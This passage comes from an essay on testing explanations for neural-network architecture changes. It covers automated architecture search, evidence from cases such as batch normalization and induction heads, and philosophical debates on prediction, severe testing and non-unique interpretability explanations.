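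| Genuine reason compared with | Difference in rank (positive means the genuine reason did worse) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reason | +73 | −5 to +477 |
| Filler text | 0 | −242 to +138 |
| No reason | +50 | 0 to +279 |

The genuine reasons had no detectable benefit, and the intervals rule out a benefit larger than about 250 ranks. That is small in a range of nearly 80,000, but it would matter to a search that was already close to the hidden word.

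This result may not apply to ASI-Arch. The models in the word game gave their reasons before learning the ranks, so their reasons added little to the words they proposed. ASI-Arch's analyses describe what happened in an experiment, so they could help with the next proposal even if the stated mechanism is wrong.

Pan and colleagues also asked the three models to predict whether their proposals would rank in the top 100. On average, the models gave their proposals a 48 to 75 percent chance, but only 7 to 12 percent ranked that high. On one hidden word, the search succeeded in all five runs when it kept the best guesses and in one of five when it kept random ones, but neither method detectably favoured accurate predictions. An architecture search that rewards only high scores may likewise fail to favour true explanations.

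In architecture search, the same kind of experiment would give the proposing agent different texts about the same earlier designs.

| Text in place of the genuine analysis | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Scores only | Whether the analysis helps at all |
| Analysis of an unrelated experiment | Whether it has to be about the right design |
| Correct scores with a deliberately false reason | Whether the reason has to be right |

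If false reasons worked as well as genuine ones, the analyses' usefulness would not be evidence that they were true. Even if the genuine reasons worked better, that would not prove the mechanism, because advice such as "add more gates" can help even when the explanation for it is wrong.

Recording predictions about the mechanism before training would help with that. One of ASI-Arch's finalists, for example, gives each path through the network a minimum share of the signal, supposedly to stop important paths from shutting down. If that explanation is right, removing the minimum should make some path's share fall towards zero and the loss rise. If the loss rises while every path stays open, the minimum must help in some other way.

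A system that already trains networks automatically could run these tests with a modest amount of extra compute. ASI-Arch's exploration stage used about 10,000 GPU hours, or 5.6 per experiment. Training 100 new designs with each of the four kinds of text would take about 2,260 GPU hours, 11 percent of the whole project's total. Training DeltaNet and the five finalists ten times each at the smallest size would take about 340 GPU hours.

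An agent can write an explanation much faster than anyone can test it, and few people would check 1,773 analyses by hand. One solution would be to add an explanation to the shared memory only after testing it with an experiment that could contradict it. One extra run for every design would double the compute used for exploration. Testing only the best 105 designs, with one ablation and three random seeds each, would add about 1,780 GPU hours.

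## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares one explanation from each of the eight cases with the five kinds of evidence. "For" and "against" show whether the results count for or against the explanation, and a dash means the main studies did not include that test.

| Explanation | Matched control | Ablation | Measurement | Intervention | Novel prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
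| Published transformer changes: their inventors' various reasons | Mostly against | – | – | – | – | Often no gain left to explain |
| HRM: a brain-like hierarchy | Mostly against | Against | For | Mixed | – | Failed as the main cause |
| Batch normalization: less internal covariate shift | For, at high learning rates | Against | Against | Against | – | Simplest version failed |
| Residual connections: gradients stay similar across inputs | For | – | For | For, but two things changed | – | Plausible for the start of training |
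| Hyper-connections: mixing the streams lowers the loss | Against | Mixed | Weakly against | – | – | Failed for mHC |
| Gated linear units: quadratic pieces or better conditioning | For | Mixed | For | – | For, on small problems | Undecided |
| Induction heads: the main source of in-context learning | For | For in small models, mixed in large ones | For | For | For | Holds in small models |
| A classifier designed by AI agents: global shape tokens | – | – | Against, from its code | – | Mixed | Failed |

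Supportive measurements were a poor guide to which explanations would last. Measurements of HRM matched its inventors' theory, yet most of the gain remained when ARC Prize removed the hierarchy. Measurements were more informative when they contradicted an explanation, as with batch normalization. Interventions and novel predictions are rare, and only the explanation about induction heads has clear support from both, which came from a single experiment.

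Some of the disputes lasted because nobody had trained a network with one particular combination of parts. Two parts, each present or absent, give four combinations. The original studies of HRM and mHC each left out a combination that another group later trained, after which the improvement was attributed to a different part. Testing every combination soon requires many training runs, though, because five parts give 32 networks, or 96 runs with three seeds each.

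The timing of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it lasted. Batch normalization and HRM were each designed with an explanation in mind, and both explanations failed. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed shattered gradients about two years after residual connections had succeeded, and their explanation has better evidence than either. Eight hand-picked cases can't show how often early explanations are right, but they show that an explanation can come before the design and still be wrong.

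### Whether prediction counts for more

A successful prediction seems much more convincing than an explanation of a known result, which is puzzling if timing matters so little. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known evidence *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant.

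Patrick Maher argues for predictivism with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then lists the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses before the first, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both propose the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

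The opposing view is that only the relation between the theory and the evidence matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible. Suppose a quantity inside a network is certain to track the gain if it causes the gain, and has a 5 percent chance of tracking it otherwise. If researchers already had grounds for giving the quantity a 30 percent chance of being the cause, finding that it tracks the gain raises this to 90 percent. If they picked it from dozens of candidates and gave it a 2 percent chance, the same finding raises this only to 29 percent, and neither result depends on when they proposed the hypothesis.

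Colin Howson added a simple example of accommodation that works. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, counts the black ones and concludes that about the same proportion of all the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis came from the data, and the data support it well. Estimates of seed noise from repeated training runs work the same way. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters, and argues that Maher's analysis gives no scientifically significant reason to think it does.

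Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means adjusting a theory to accidents in the data. A successful prediction then matters because it is a sign that the theory isn't overfitted. Philosophers call this kind of position *weak predictivism*, to distinguish it from *strong predictivism*, which holds that prediction is better in itself.

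Two results from the cases fit Hitchcock and Sober's proposal. Verma's rule for when Dynamic Tanh would help worked on the runs used to construct it but did no better than chance on other model sizes, as an overfitted rule would. Zhang and colleagues' formula for hyper-connections left almost no room for adjustment, so its agreement with the measured losses is good evidence even if they derived it after seeing those losses.

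Evidence can therefore count as novel even if everyone already knows it, as long as no one used it to construct the theory. Einstein did not use the known oddities of Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so explaining them still supported the theory. But outsiders rarely know what evidence a researcher used. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data that she had already gathered. Most people feel that this misrepresents how strong her evidence is. On Hitchcock and Sober's account, they are right, because she has hidden an opportunity to overfit.

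### Severe tests

Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Faster training with batch normalization met the first condition for the internal covariate shift explanation but not the second, because many other mechanisms could also have made training faster. By adding shifting noise, Santurkar and colleagues created a test that the explanation could easily fail, and it failed.

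The second condition also explains why searching for an explanation can weaken it. Suppose again that an irrelevant quantity has a 5 percent chance of tracking a gain. If researchers choose one such quantity in advance, it passes as an explanation 5 percent of the time. If they try 20 independent ones and report the best, at least one passes by chance 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). They can bring the chance of a false success back to 5 percent by testing the best quantity on networks they didn't use in the search.

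Mayo's opponents accept the *likelihood principle*, which states that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes them. In the example, the match is 20 times more probable if the winning quantity is the cause than if it isn't, and this ratio is the same whether researchers tried one quantity or 20. Followers of the principle can still be cautious by giving each candidate in a long list a low starting probability, as in the 2 percent example above. Mayo's approach has a practical advantage for machine learning because researchers can report how many explanations they tried, whereas readers may never agree on starting probabilities.

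Mayo also warns against treating evidence against one hypothesis as proof of another. A white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it barely supports the hypothesis that 90 percent of them are white. Similarly, the experiments that counted against internal covariate shift made a smoother loss surface look like the natural replacement, but they did little to rule out higher learning rates or limits on activation size as explanations.

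The blended-key experiment on induction heads is predictivists' best example, since Olsson and colleagues already had the explanation when they changed the architecture. But the experiment would have been informative whenever they thought of the explanation, because one-layer models could have failed to acquire in-context learning. The AI agents in HypoExplore also recorded predictions before training, but most of those predictions were hardly more accurate than always expecting an improvement. These cases support weak predictivism. An advance prediction is valuable when it prevents researchers from adjusting the explanation to fit the result and when the result could easily have contradicted it.

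### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations can pass even a severe test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many did in a setting small enough to search exhaustively. They studied *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to find the algorithm that a trained network uses, and asked whether only one explanation meets the field's usual standards. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations.

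One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could work this out as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give every correct answer on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation that fits its activations. The circuits averaged 536 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

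They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could hold each intermediate step. To test a placement, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the outputs still matched. For both algorithms, they found placements that passed the test perfectly, 159 in total. Even interventions like this one can therefore fail to distinguish between two algorithms.

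Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

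Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as checking an explanation against several criteria and requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider that an explanation may not need to be unique. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

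These results are about what a trained network computes, whereas explaining a modification means explaining why training with it produces a better network. The networks were also tiny. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Their definition of conflicting explanations is useful for the architecture cases. Two explanations conflict only if they address the same question at the same level of detail and propose different mechanisms. By this standard, the short-path and similar-gradient explanations of residual connections hardly conflict, and neither do the quadratic-piece and better-conditioning explanations of gated linear units. The two explanations of mHC's gain do conflict, because the gain can't come almost entirely from the gates and also mainly from the mixing.

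When explanations do conflict, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which one is correct. Testing more kinds of network also helps, much as extra functions did in the small networks. For example, any explanation of why Dynamic Tanh can replace layer normalization must also be consistent with its failure in ResNet-50.

### How much theory to expect

Jeffares and van der Schaar think many explanations aren't worth the effort of telling apart. They write mainly about curiosities such as grokking, which rarely appear in practical systems, and distinguish *narrow ad hoc hypotheses* about a single curiosity from *broad explanatory theories* about how networks learn. Double descent was valuable because it challenged the broad theory that once a model is large enough to overfit, making it larger only makes it worse. It showed that errors can fall again, which is relevant to anyone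 deciding how large a model to train. Jeffares and van der Schaar's satirical prime-number theory, by contrast, is deliberately narrow.

One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is better than a random one. Another objection is that "ad hoc" describes how someone proposed a hypothesis, and a hypothesis proposed to rescue a theory can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed as an ad hoc rescue and physicists later detected. Narrow explanations can also be very useful. The discovery that the Sophia optimizer's advantage depended on poorly shuffled data concerns one codebase, but it saved others from adopting Sophia for the wrong reason.

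Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a broad theory is already emerging. They call it *learning mechanics* because, like the physics of gases, it would predict overall quantities such as loss and curvature without following every component.

One of their best examples concerns the learning rate, which they write as

η = η₀ · (width)ᶜ,

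where the width is the number of units in a layer. Mathematical work on extremely wide networks showed that if training neither stalls nor explodes, there are only two possibilities. Either the features that the network detects stay fixed, or they continue to change. A method called μP chooses exponents such as c so that features continue to change. With ordinary settings, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, but with μP it stays almost constant. Researchers can therefore tune a small model and use the same η₀ for a large one. This could also make it cheaper to tune two architectures equally, the step missing from many of the comparisons in which gains disappeared. The theory strictly applies only in the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

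Architecture is one of the least developed areas of the theory. Simon and colleagues list normalization layers, residual streams, attention and gates among the open problems. Theorists can solve two main kinds of model mathematically. Deep linear networks have complicated training but compute only linear functions. Kernel methods compute nonlinear functions but keep their features fixed, and the conditioning explanation of gated linear units uses a model of this kind. Real networks compute nonlinear functions and also change their features during training, and theorists can solve only a few special cases that do both.

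*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, questions how useful learning mechanics will be. It argues that the field has mostly reproduced results already known from experiments, which philosophers call accommodation. It counts μP as the notable exception, but adds that researchers could have derived such rules from experiments or very simple models.

The reviewer became more positive within days, after reading about the research that led to μP. That research had built up over several years, so it wasn't one person's isolated success, and its predictions held up in practice. The reviewer still thought that a theory of why particular architectural choices work was far from established. Simon and colleagues largely agree, and list such a theory as future work. They and the reviewer disagree more about how much to expect from what theorists have done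 so far.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) considers how much understanding the field needs. It distinguishes clear concepts, scientific knowledge and reliable performance, and argues that AI has advanced by using performance tests in place of the other two. Medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands, but deep learning has the further difficulty that it is often unclear whether to look for an explanation in single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data.

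Nguyen also distinguishes between getting similar numbers when repeating an experiment and reaching the same conclusion when the setup changes. Many transformer modifications failed to meet the second standard in Narang and colleagues' comparison.

For Nguyen, how much understanding is needed depends on the purpose. Performance tests may be enough for making systems more capable, but not for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because designers need to anticipate failures in situations no test has covered. Choosing an architecture usually carries lower stakes. An engineer can adopt SwiGLU because it performed better in matched comparisons, without knowing why it works. An explanation matters more when the engineer has to decide whether the gain will last in a much larger network, or what to change next.

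### Useful explanations that are false

Pragmatists argue that an explanation doesn't have to be true if it helps people predict and control a system. Batch normalization seems to support this view. Ioffe and Szegedy designed it to reduce internal covariate shift, and it became one of the most successful layers in deep learning, although their explanation of why it works was probably wrong.

A false explanation can work for a while because a modification often changes several things at once. Suppose it changes A and B, but only B produces the gain. An explanation that attributes the gain to A will seem correct for every design that changes both, and will fail when someone changes A alone. Someone who believes the explanation may also keep A after it has become a drawback.

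Three of the cases show what this can cost:

- In 2020, two years after the noise experiment, researchers were still designing an algorithm to limit internal covariate shift.
- HRM's inventors defended its gradient shortcut partly on biological grounds, but the shortcut greatly reduced accuracy when Jolicoeur-Martineau put it into the Tiny Recursive Model.
- DeepSeek kept the mixing in mHC because it thought the streams needed it to exchange information, and so missed the faster implementation that became possible when Zhang and colleagues removed it.

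A pragmatist can fairly answer that these explanations had stopped being useful. But then one successful design can't show that an explanation is useful, since the next design may depend on the part that is false. The pragmatist's view also allows for explanations that are partly right. Ioffe and Szegedy, for example, were right that the scale of activations matters, and later methods that control this scale in other ways also work.

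The pragmatic standard becomes more demanding when researchers use an explanation to design something that rival explanations give no reason to try. Queiruga's Gated Quadratic Unit passed such a test on a small curve-fitting problem, but nobody has yet shown that it also works in language models.
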